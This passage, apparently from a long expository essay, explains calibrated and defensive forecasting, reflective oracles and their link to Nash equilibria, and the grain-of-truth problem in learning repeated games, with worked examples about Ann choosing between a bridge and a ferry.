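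| Foster and Hart, 2018 | Definite number | Today's number | Small error after pooling nearby forecasts |
| Perdomo | Random choice among definite rules | Today's number | Small error on every continuous test in a list |

In the minimax proof, each outcome can depend on all earlier forecasts and outcomes, although the 1998 abstract has Nature choose the whole sequence at the start, which would rule out any reaction. Ann may also know the method, so she can calculate the odds of each possible forecast today. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual opponent similarly, as one who sees everything except the forecaster's randomisation.

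Foster and Vohra's theorem is therefore not about public predictions. The forecaster could publish the odds ("0.49 or 0.51, with equal chances") and wait until Ann has crossed before drawing his number. The numbers drawn would be calibrated, but the odds might not help anyone. If Ann takes the bridge whenever the average of the published odds is below 0.5, those averages will be as badly calibrated as the forecasts in the first table.

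### Pooling nearby forecasts

Part of the problem is that the measure is calculated separately for forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. In an example from Foster and Hart's 2018 paper, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast is far off on its own, but it rains on 90 of the 300 days overall, which is 30%. *Smooth calibration* compares averages over neighbouring forecasts, giving gradually less weight to forecasts that are further apart.

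By this measure, the forecaster in the first table did well from the third morning on, because his forecasts averaged 0.50 and Ann took the bridge half the time. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic method achieves smooth calibration against every possible agent, using only a fixed number of recent mornings. Since the method involves no chance, Ann gains nothing by hearing the forecast early. *Weak calibration*, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2004, is essentially equivalent to smooth calibration.

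A smoothly calibrated forecaster also finds self-consistent forecasts. Suppose he forecasts the share of commuters who take the bridge, and this share depends continuously on his announcement. On most mornings he must then announce a number close to a fixed point, even though he doesn't know the reaction function. This is hard to compute when one announcement contains many numbers, because the method must solve a fixed-point problem every round, and computer scientists believe that no fast general procedure for such problems exists. Ordinary calibration needs only a minimax calculation, which is much easier.

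In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart argue that pooling does very little harm to the users of a forecast, because someone whose decisions change gradually will treat 0.49 and 0.51 alike. That is true of such a person, but many decisions have a cut-off. Suppose the ferryman prepares his boat only when the forecast makes the ferry more likely than the bridge. When the forecast gives the bridge a probability of 0.49, he prepares the boat and Ann takes the bridge. When it gives 0.51, he stays at home and she comes to the landing. He is wrong every morning, even though the forecaster is smoothly calibrated.

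### Defensive forecasting

For yes-or-no events, a deterministic method can be very simple. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed one, *defensive forecasting*, in 2005, and Perdomo and Recht (2025) survey later work based on it in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*. The forecaster imagines a gambler, Sceptic, who tries to get rich by betting against the forecasts. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* explains that the method is called defensive because the forecaster is defending himself against Sceptic.

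A ticket pays 1 if Ann takes the bridge and nothing otherwise. Before each forecast, Sceptic declares how many tickets S(p) he would buy at every possible price p, with negative numbers meaning that he would sell. The forecaster then announces p, which becomes the price. If y is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the ferry, Sceptic gains S(p)(y − p). As long as S has no jumps, the forecaster can prevent any gain:

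1. If S(1) is zero or positive, he announces 1. Sceptic pays the full value of each ticket and cannot profit.
2. If not, but S(0) is zero or negative, he announces 0. Sceptic gives tickets away and again cannot profit.
3. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it equals zero somewhere in between. He announces that number, and Sceptic places no bet.

This result holds whatever Ann does and whether or not she has heard p. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with a general version of it in 2004, and *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the idea back to Levin. The last step uses the intermediate value theorem, as did the earlier proof that a continuous reaction function has a fixed point. Here the theorem is applied to Sceptic's betting plan, which is continuous, so Ann's reactions don't have to be.

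To get good forecasts, the forecaster needs a Sceptic who would profit from bad ones. The algorithm called K29 uses one who bets that past errors will repeat themselves. His stake at price p is the sum of all past errors, each weighted by how close that day's forecast was to p:

S(p) = Σ k(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ).

Take the weight k(p, pᵢ) = 1 − |p − pᵢ| and the first two mornings of the table. The errors were −0.80 at 0.80 and +0.70 at 0.30, so

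S(p) = 0.70(1 − |p − 0.30|) − 0.80(1 − |p − 0.80|).

This is 0.33 at p = 0, −0.43 at p = 1, and zero at p = 0.5. The third forecast is therefore 0.5, and Ann takes the ferry. The next four are 0.13, 0.53, 0.36 and 0.53, and over time the forecasts gather around 0.5.

### Perdomo's guarantee

Perdomo applies this to public predictions about many people. Each person has some recorded features x, such as age or past exam results. The forecaster announces p, and the outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way, including with sudden jumps as p changes, as long as y stays within fixed limits. Jumps matter in practice because school counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a threshold. The predictions are assumed not to affect the features.

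Accuracy here means passing a list of tests. A test is a function c(x, p), and the forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero. The constant test c = 1 checks whether the average forecast is close to the average outcome. A test that equals 1 for students under sixteen and 0 for everyone else checks this within that group. Each test amounts to a betting plan for Sceptic.

The algorithm runs K29 for n rounds, which produces n forecasting rules, one per round. For each new person, the finished predictor picks one of those rules at random and announces its forecast. With a finite list of m tests, each with values between −1 and 1, the error on every test is at most

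√(m/n) + 4√((log m + log(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten tests, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.04.

The tests must be continuous in p, an essential condition that Perdomo's formal results include but the informal summary leaves out. Without it, a test could equal 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and −1 for all others. Against the Ann with the threshold, this test's average is the average distance between forecast and outcome, which is at least 0.5 for every forecaster. A forecaster can't fail a continuous test in this way, because the test must have almost the same value at 0.499 and 0.501.

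Perdomo also shows that for yes-or-no events, a forecaster who passes suitable tests is performatively stable under squared error, relative to a chosen class of rules. Unlike earlier proofs that repeated retraining reaches a stable predictor, this proof doesn't assume that people react smoothly to predictions.

But a stable predictor may be the worst available. In Perdomo's example, Ann takes the bridge with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so there is no fixed point. A forecaster who mixes evenly between 0.5 and a number just above it can come as close as he likes to passing every continuous test. His expected squared error is about 0.25, as high as any forecast could make it. If he always announced 0, Ann would take the bridge one time in a hundred and his expected squared error would be 0.01. Always announcing 1 would give the same error.

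Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer people as well as forecast accurately. The example supports only part of this. Every number the forecaster could announce is within 0.01 of the resulting probability, so he can move away from 0.5 and remain almost completely honest. But he cannot use accuracy to decide whether to move to 0 or to 1, which lead Ann to opposite choices. He would need another reason to prefer one, such as the cost of repairing the bridge.

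### Calibrated forecasts that say little

Calibration is a weak standard even when nobody reacts to the forecast. Suppose Ann alternates between the ferry and the bridge whatever anyone says. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) compares three forecasters facing such a sequence. One always announces 0.5, one announces 0 and 1 in turn, and one announces 0.1 and 0.9 in turn. The first two are perfectly calibrated. The third is not, although it is far more useful than the first. Foster and Hart (2023) show that squared error separates the two calibrated forecasters, since it is 0 for the one that announces 0 and 1 in turn and 0.25 for the one that always announces 0.5.

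An employer could add checks, such as looking at even and odd mornings separately. This exposes the constant forecaster if Ann alternates every day, but not if she takes the ferry twice, then the bridge twice, and repeats. Checking the mornings that follow two ferry trips would expose him in that case. But Foster and Vohra report that a randomising forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such checks, including the list of all checks that a computer program could carry out.

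They also describe a theorem of Sandroni's that covers tests of every kind. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and will very probably pass anyone who announces the true probabilities. Then a forecaster who knows the test and may randomise has a method that will very probably pass it on any sequence of outcomes, even if he knows nothing about the weather or about Ann.

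## Reflective oracles: machines that can be asked about themselves

Contrary is the program that obtains a prediction about itself and does the opposite. It defeats any predictor that is a program and always gives a definite answer. Fallenstein and colleagues drop both conditions. Their *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that no program can replace, and it may answer some questions at random. These two changes allow it to answer questions about every program, including programs that consult it while they run.

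In computer science, an oracle is a device that answers questions of a fixed kind in a single step, by unspecified means. The best-known example is a halting oracle, which determines whether an ordinary program will eventually stop. If Even and Odd, the players of matching pennies, both had access to a halting oracle, they still could not predict each other, because a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use the same oracle.

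*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes why a stronger oracle of the same kind doesn't solve the problem for programs that forecast sequences. For any oracle that never randomises, the best predictor of the sequences in Solomonoff's class is too complex to compute with that oracle. A more powerful oracle can compute it but also makes new sequences possible, and the new oracle can't compute the best predictor of those.

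### The question and the cutoff

The programs in this construction output 0 or 1. They can toss a coin with any rational probability of heads, and they can query the oracle O. Each query is a question of the form "Does T output 1 with probability above p?", where T is a program, given as source code, and p is a fraction. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. It answers every query independently, even if a program sends the same one twice, so the probabilities O(T, p) that it returns 1 describe it completely. T may also query O, in which case its behaviour depends on O.

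Suppose for now that T always halts, and let q be the probability that it outputs 1 when it runs with O. The oracle is *reflective* if the following holds for every T and p:

- If p is below q, it always says yes, so O(T, p) = 1.
- If p is above q, it always says no, so O(T, p) = 0.
- If p equals q, it may say yes with any probability.

The last line allows for Contrary. Contrary queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, Contrary outputs 1 with probability q = 1 − x.

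1. If x is below 1/2, then q is above 1/2. The oracle must then always say yes, so x = 1, which contradicts the assumption.
2. If x is above 1/2, then q is below 1/2. The oracle must then always say no, so x = 0, which is again a contradiction.
3. If x = 1/2, then q = 1/2. The query is exactly at the cutoff, where the oracle may say yes with any probability, including 1/2.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query yes or no with probability 1/2 each. It cannot randomize its answers to nearby queries about Contrary, and always answers yes if p is 0.49 and no if p is 0.51.

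If Contrary's query uses 0.3 instead of 1/2, Contrary must output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7 instead of 1/2. Repeating the query doesn't let Contrary prove the oracle wrong either. Suppose Contrary sends the original query ten times and outputs 1 only if all ten answers are no. If x is the probability of a yes to each query, Contrary outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)¹⁰. This must again equal 1/2, so the oracle answers yes about 6.7% of the time.

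### Recovering a probability

The oracle answers only yes or no, but a program can find q by asking repeatedly. Suppose that q = 0.3. The program asks whether q is above 0.5, and the answer is no. It then asks about 0.25 (yes), 0.375 (no) and 0.3125 (no), so q lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to less than a thousandth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this search never runs T. It only sends T's code to the oracle, so two programs can predict each other without starting an endless chain of simulations.

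The search still converges to the correct value when an answer is random. If T is Contrary, the oracle answers only the first query at random. If that answer is yes, the search moves to the upper half, gets a no to every later query, and converges to 0.5 from above. If it is no, the search converges to 0.5 from below.

However, no program can find the exact value of q in every case. After any number of steps, the search has only narrowed q to an interval. Two different answers to the same query would prove that p = q, but even a thousand identical answers would not settle whether p = q, because the oracle may give the same answer every time when they are equal.

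Without this limitation, a program could calculate its own q exactly and then react as Ann does in her most troublesome case, where she takes the bridge if and only if the forecast is below 0.5. That reaction function has no fixed point, so no reflective oracle could exist. A program with a reflective oracle can try to imitate her by asking whether q is above 0.5, but the oracle may answer randomly when q is exactly 0.5. The program can then output 1 with any probability between 0 and 1, including 0.5, so q = 0.5 is a fixed point.

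### Why such an oracle exists

One program's queries can concern a second program whose queries concern the first, and there are infinitely many programs, so we cannot settle the answers one at a time as we did for Contrary. Fallenstein and colleagues settle them all at once with a fixed-point theorem. They start from a candidate, an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, which has two parts:

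- query(T, p) is the probability that the oracle says yes to the query (T, p).
- eval(T) is the supposed probability that T outputs 1.

The two parts of an arbitrary candidate need not agree with each other or with what the programs do. The proof treats a partly finished run as a program, so the list also contains a number for every state a program can reach.

An update rule then gives, for each candidate, a set of permitted new candidates. It works as follows, with a prime marking the new numbers:

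1. If eval(T) is above p, then query′(T, p) = 1. If it is below p, then query′(T, p) = 0. If they are equal, query′(T, p) can be anything from 0 to 1.
2. If T's next step is ordinary computation that leaves it in state N, then eval′(T) = eval(N).
3. If T's next step is a coin toss that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise, then eval′(T) = r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′).
4. If T's next step is a query (S, p), the same formula applies with r = query(S, p), where N is the state after a yes and N′ the state after a no.
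5. If T stops with output 1 or 0, then eval′(T) is 1 or 0.

A fixed point is a candidate that belongs to its own set of permitted updates. Its oracle gives the right answers about the numbers in eval, and those numbers match what the programs do with the answers. For Contrary, the rules require that eval = 1 − query and that query is 1 or 0 unless eval is exactly 1/2. The only solution is eval = query = 1/2.

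Kakutani's theorem would supply a fixed point if the list were finite. Ky Fan extended it in 1952 to infinite-dimensional spaces of this kind, and the conditions are much the same:

- The space of candidates must be compact and convex. It is a product of intervals from 0 to 1, and such a product is always convex and, by a theorem of Tychonoff, compact.
- Every set of permitted updates must be nonempty and convex. The rules either fix a number or let it range over the whole interval, so this holds.
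- The graph must be closed. Suppose that a sequence of candidates converges, that their chosen updates converge too, and that eval(T) is above p in the limit. Then eval(T) is above p for all the later candidates in the sequence, so their updates all have query′(T, p) = 1, and so does the limit. The case below p is similar, a tie imposes no condition, and the equations for eval′ carry over to the limit.

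A fixed point therefore exists. It remains to show that eval(T) is the true probability that T outputs 1, not just a consistent value. By induction on the number of steps n, eval(T) is at least the probability that T outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. If T halts with probability 1, both bounds converge to the probability that T outputs 1 as n grows, so eval(T) equals that probability.

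The proof uses Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's because of the jump in the first rule. An oracle that gives exact answers everywhere except at the cutoff must switch abruptly from no to yes as eval(T) rises past p, and Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous functions.

### Programs that may never halt

If T sometimes runs forever, the two bounds do not meet. Suppose that T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The cutoff q then only has to satisfy

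P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0),

so it can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle answers as if T output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, which shares out the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Wyeth and colleagues call the result the *completion* of T. If T never outputs anything, q can be any number from 0 to 1.

A program can produce outputs with exactly the completed probabilities, even though it cannot calculate q exactly. It draws a random number u one binary digit at a time while narrowing down q. Once it has determined which is larger, it outputs 1 if u is below q and 0 if u is above. It finishes with probability 1, even if T never finishes.

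*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a looser definition, under which the oracle may answer at random for any p between the two bounds. The search can then end at a different number each time, and the paper takes the average as the completed probability. Wyeth and colleagues return to a single cutoff, so the search always ends at the same number. The single cutoff also lets them extend the construction to programs with more than two possible outputs.

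Completion removes an obstacle for predictors like Solomonoff's, which mix the forecasts of all programs and give shorter programs more weight. Some programs stop producing forecasts, and no ordinary program can tell in general which ones will. With a reflective oracle, every program has a completed forecast that other programs can look up. Kusum describes a predictor that uses these forecasts and belongs to the class of programs it predicts. If the shortest description of a source is K bits long, this predictor gives every finite sequence, however long, at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the source gives it.

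However, part of the forecast is arbitrary. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, object that the oracle can assign the missing probability without regard to how simple the programs are, although simplicity was supposed to determine the weights. They offer a second oracle that answers questions only about the mixture's own forecasts and leaves the missing probability out. But before each output, a program using this oracle must fix the maximum number of queries it will send, so agents built on it can plan only approximately and a limited number of steps ahead. There may also be several such oracles for the same weights.

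Leike and colleagues show that no test for whether a program halts works with every reflective oracle. Suppose we write a program that runs S and outputs 1 if S ever stops, then ask the oracle whether the probability of that output is above 1/2. If S stops, the oracle must say yes. If S runs forever, the program outputs nothing, so the oracle may choose any cutoff, including one above 1/2 that makes it say yes. A yes therefore doesn't show whether S stops.

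Some reflective oracles, however, can contain information about which programs halt. Wyeth and colleagues note that if a program never outputs anything, we can choose any outputs for it and some reflective oracle will complete it with those outputs. For example, an oracle could complete an endlessly looping program so that, given the number n, it outputs 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The definition therefore constrains an oracle's answers about programs that halt far more tightly than its other answers.

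### Approximating an oracle

No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose that a program could calculate O's answer probabilities to any desired accuracy. We could then write a version of Contrary that calculates the answer to its query instead of sending it:

1. The program calculates the probability that O says yes when asked whether this same program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It allows an error of at most 1/3.
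2. It outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.
3. Nothing in this procedure is random, so the program outputs 1 either always or never. The query is then not at the cutoff, and O must answer it with certainty.
4. An error of 1/3 is too small to confuse a certain yes with a certain no, so the program does the opposite of what O says. O is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is reflective.

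Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is nevertheless *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer probability that converges to the correct value, though nobody can say how close the current guess is. Their program lists all possible queries in a fixed order and builds the oracle in stages:

1. At stage k, it fills in a table with a probability of yes for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
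2. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps, using the table as their oracle. If a run needs more time or more queries than the table covers, it counts as having no output.
3. It rejects the table if these runs already contradict it, for example if T outputs 1 with probability above p but the table does not give a certain yes to (T, p).
4. If the table passes, the program extends it to stage k + 1, changing the earlier entries by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table.

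The search never runs out of tables, because rounding a true reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program returns to it only finitely many times, and every entry eventually stops changing. But a table can pass a million stages and fail later, so the program can never determine which of its entries are final.

This is a large improvement on the existence proof, which gave no way to approach an oracle. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this result to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that predicts with Solomonoff's method and plans ahead. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle has an algorithm that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped, which is better than anyone has shown for the original. The paper still describes the model's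 assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious limitation. The number of tables alone makes the search useless in practice, since by stage 10 each of ten entries has 1,025 possible values, which gives about 10³⁰ tables.

### Matching pennies with a shared oracle

Suppose that Even and Odd are programs with access to each other's code and to the same reflective oracle. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let e and s be the probabilities that Even and Odd show heads. Even wants to know which side of the coin has the higher expected payoff, but the oracle only answers questions about the outputs of programs. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore turn the comparison into a program. It runs Odd's code to see what Even would win with heads and with tails, and outputs 1 with probability

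(1 + payoff from heads − payoff from tails)/2.

Heads wins with probability s and tails with probability 1 − s, so the comparison program outputs 1 with probability (1 + s − (1 − s))/2 = s. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when heads is the better choice. Even asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Odd does the same with a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability 1 − e.

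The reflection condition now leaves only one possibility:

1. If s is above 1/2, Even always shows heads, so e = 1. Odd's comparison program then never outputs 1, so Odd always shows tails and s = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If s is below 1/2, Even always shows tails, so e = 0. Odd then always shows heads and s = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So s = 1/2. If e were above or below 1/2, Odd would always show the same side, so e must be 1/2 too.

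This is the Nash equilibrium, although neither player tosses a coin or sets out to be unpredictable. Each asks which side pays more and follows the answer. The two sides pay equally, so each query is exactly at the cutoff, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. If a match on heads is worth 7 to Even instead of 1, and a loss is still worth 0, Even's two options pay equally when 7s = 1 − s. The oracle must then say yes to Even half the time and to Odd one time in eight. (Even's comparison program has to divide the payoffs by 7 first, so that its probability stays between 0 and 1.)

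Each player's program sends one query and stops. A comparison program runs the other player's program, which also sends one query and stops, so the players avoid the earlier problem of endless simulation. A single query about the comparison always gets an answer, whereas if the players estimated both payoffs by repeated queries, no finite number of queries could show that the payoffs were equal.

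The oracle must also answer each query independently. If it gave everyone the same answer to the same query, Odd could send Even's query, learn what Even was about to do, and win every time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players with two actions each, the players' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflection condition for their queries. Players with more actions can compare them in pairs, keeping the better one. Leike and colleagues extend the result to games that go on forever, where every player responds optimally to the others, even after moves that nobody makes. Since some reflective oracle is limit-computable, a program can approximate these strategies too.

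The connection also works in the other direction. If finitely many programs send queries only about one another, and no program sends more than a fixed number, Fallenstein and colleagues can turn their queries into a game whose Nash equilibria supply the answers. For Contrary this game has three players:

- The first player chooses the oracle's answer. No pays 1/2, and yes pays the probability that Contrary outputs 1.
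- The second player chooses the answer that Contrary receives. This has to be a separate draw with the same odds, because the oracle answers each query independently.
- The third player plays a variant of matching pennies against the second, with payoffs that force the second player's odds to equal the first's.

If the first player says yes with probability x, Contrary outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The first player is willing to randomize only if 1 − x = 1/2, so x = 1/2. Anyone who can solve the game can therefore find these answers without an infinite search.

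### Choosing and sharing an oracle

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the reflection condition does not choose between them. Suppose that Ann and Ben each go to the bridge or the ferry and hope to meet. Meeting at the bridge is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the ferry is worth 0.5, and missing each other is worth nothing. If both ask a shared oracle which crossing pays more, three results are possible:

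| Each goes to the bridge with probability | Chance that they meet | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the bridge has an expected value of 1/3 × 1 and the ferry 2/3 × 0.5, so the two are equal. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle. They fix the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium odds and use the existence proof to fill in the rest. Ann and Ben may therefore have an oracle that always sends them to the ferry. Each would be right to go there, since the other will, although both would prefer the bridge. The search by Leike and colleagues settles on one oracle, but which one depends on the order in which it tries the tables, not on what Ann and Ben want.

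The same difficulty arose with the newspaper, which had three correct forecasts about a bank run, but here it applies to all programs at once. Choosing an oracle means choosing one fixed point that covers every query that any program could make about any other.

Ann and Ben must also use the same oracle. Suppose hers is the one that sends them both to the bridge, and his is the one that sends them both to the ferry. Then she will go to the bridge every morning and he will go to the ferry. Each oracle is correct about programs that consult it, but Ann's model of Ben is wrong because he consults a different oracle. Knowing his source code does not help her unless she also knows how his oracle breaks ties and selects equilibria.

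Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. It partly succeeds, since a player's model of the world can include other players as programs without listing them separately. But the theorem doesn't explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium. The reflection condition for the players' queries is equivalent to the equilibrium condition, so assuming they share a reflective oracle already assumes their expectations agree.

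Wyeth and colleagues see the same weakness. People have limited time to think, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning must end somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one way to model where it ends. They find it hard to justify assuming that everybody's reasoning ends in the same place, though they speculate that this might be reasonable for people who share a culture. The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both its surroundings and itself.

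## Learning to predict agents who are predicting you

Players who share a reflective oracle can look up the probabilities of each other's actions before the first move. Without one, they have to learn by watching each other play. Suppose Even and Odd play matching pennies every day and remember every result. Each starts with a prior over the strategies the other might be using, where a *strategy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. After each round, both players update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, then choose whatever has the highest expected payoff, giving later rounds less weight.

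If Odd had a fixed habit, Even would only need to collect enough data to learn it. But Odd is learning too, and will drop any habit that Even seems to have noticed, so it isn't obvious that either player's forecasts will ever become accurate.

### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which players learn to predict one another. Each player's prior must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Suppose this holds in an infinitely repeated game where all players know their own payoffs and choose best responses to their beliefs. Then, with probability 1, their forecasts converge to the true probabilities, and play eventually comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

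The forecasts converge because evidence soon outweighs a small prior. Suppose Odd always shows heads, but Even initially gives this strategy a probability of only 1% and gives the other 99% to Odd flipping a fair coin. After ten heads, Even gives the always-heads strategy a probability of 91% and forecasts a 96% chance of heads on the next round.

Once the forecasts are nearly right, each player's best response to the forecast is nearly a best response to the other's real behaviour, as a Nash equilibrium requires. Players may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, because they never see what follows it. The theorem therefore guarantees only that their play resembles that of an equilibrium, and their strategies may not form one.

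The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies for which the condition holds. If each player's prior covers the class, each player's best response to that prior must also belong to it. Otherwise, rational players will do things their opponents had ruled out.

### A small class that works

Leike and colleagues illustrate the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, Ann and Ben separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

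| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Ann defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The class consists of *grim triggers*. A player with the grim trigger for round t cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes a grim trigger that never defects first.

Suppose Ann is sure that Ben uses one of these strategies but doesn't know which. Once either of them has defected, she expects him to defect forever, so she should do the same. Until then, she has to decide when to defect. If she is sure that he will cooperate this round, she loses 1/4 now by waiting one more round, but gains 3/4 next round if he is still cooperating then. If she values the next round at 0.9 of this one, she should wait whenever the chance that he will still be cooperating is above 1/(3 × 0.9), or about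 37%. Whatever her prior, her best response is to cooperate up to some round and defect afterwards, which is itself a grim trigger. The same is true of Ben, so both priors contain a grain of truth. Either they cooperate forever or, from some round on, they both defect forever.

This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If Ben might be using it, Ann may do best to defect shortly before she expects him to and then cooperate for a round to see whether he cooperates again, and neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat does this.

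### Why best responses leave the class

The same thing happens in matching pennies. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that in many repeated games, players with suitably open-minded beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. In one of his examples, each player gives some probability to only three strategies for the other: always showing heads, always showing tails, and tossing a fair coin every time. None of the three is a best response to these beliefs, because a best response has to use what the player learns. One best response for Even is to copy Odd's first move forever, and one for Odd is to play the opposite of Even's first move forever.

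Suppose both show heads in the first round. From then on Even shows heads and Odd shows tails, so Even loses every time. After two rounds, Even has seen Odd show heads once and tails once, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the fair coin. Odd could then show tails a thousand times without changing Even's mind, because Even assigned zero probability to "heads once, then tails forever".

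A larger class does not necessarily help. Suppose each player thinks that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Each then shows whichever side has the higher expected payoff given the other's record, so neither is tossing a coin. Nachbar (2003) remarks in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that it is as if each were certain of being the more sophisticated player. In a standard version of this model, both players show heads about half the time in the long run, and each forecasts roughly even odds for the other's next move, even though that move is already determined. An observer who only counted heads might wrongly think they had reached the equilibrium.

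We can add more complicated strategies to the class, but the best response then becomes more complicated too. The class of all possible strategies contains every best response, but no prior lets a player learn to predict all of its members, because for any forecasting rule Even uses, some strategy does the opposite of what the rule forecasts, as in Legg's argument about sequences.

### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

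Nachbar turned this into a theorem about any class of strategies and any beliefs. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from the class, each learns to forecast the other's next move accurately, except in a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Caution and symmetry.** If the class contains a strategy for one player, it also contains simple variants of it for both players, such as the same rule with heads and tails swapped.
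- **Purity.** For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a definite one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed positive probability.
- **Consistency.** Each player has a strategy in the class that is as close as we like to a best response, and stays so after every history that the player thinks possible.

The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies it runs as follows:

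1. Take any definite strategy for Even in the class. By caution and symmetry, the class contains a twin for Odd that works out what Even's strategy will show and shows the other side. Against this twin, Even loses every round.
2. By learnability, Even would learn to forecast the twin's moves if Odd used it.
3. Even would then expect to lose round after round by continuing with the same strategy, when tossing a fair coin would break even. The strategy is therefore not a best response to Even's beliefs.
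4. Now suppose that a randomising strategy were a best response. Every definite strategy made up of choices it might make would then be equally good, since otherwise Even would do better to drop the worse choices. By purity, the class contains one of these definite strategies, but step 3 has already ruled it out.

A similar argument works if players only come close to a best response. However patient the players are, the theorem covers games such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, in which a player can secure more by randomising than by any definite action. If players care little about the future, it covers every game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always gives a higher payoff within a round, and randomising secures no more than the 1/4 that defection guarantees.

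Learnability is the obvious condition to question. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not everything in the class. With this weaker requirement, learning is consistent in many of the games covered by Nachbar's theorem, including coordination games. This is a good reply because a rational opponent would have no reason to use many of the strategies that Nachbar's players must be able to predict.

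### Payoffs that only one player knows

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, conclude that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know exactly what the others want cannot learn to predict each other from their observed actions. This result places no conditions on the players' priors or on how they learn.

Suppose that before the first round of matching pennies, we add a small random amount, positive or negative, to each player's payoff in each of the four cells. For example, Odd might get 1.02 instead of 1 for showing tails against heads. The amounts come from a continuous range and never change, and each player knows only the amounts added to their own payoffs. Suppose also, for now, that the players think only about the current round.

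1. As in the one-round game, no pair of definite choices is compatible with two good forecasts, because one player would switch.
2. If both forecasts are good, somebody must therefore be randomising. A rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected payoff.
3. Let p be Odd's forecast of the probability that Even shows heads. Odd expects 1 − 2p from heads and 1.02p − (1 − p) from tails. These are equal only if p = 2/4.02, or about 0.4975.
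4. Odd's forecast depends on Odd's prior and on the moves so far. It does not depend on Odd's private payoffs, because Even doesn't know them and cannot act on them. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so Odd can have at most about a million different forecasts.
5. Odd's payoffs determine the one forecast at which Odd would randomise. Chance drew them from a continuous range, so the probability that this number is on the list of possible forecasts is zero. That remains true when we combine the lists for all rounds, and the same argument applies to Even.

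So at least one player makes a bad forecast in every round. An equilibrium exists, but each player's equilibrium odds depend on the other's payoffs, and nothing in the play leads both players to use exactly those odds.

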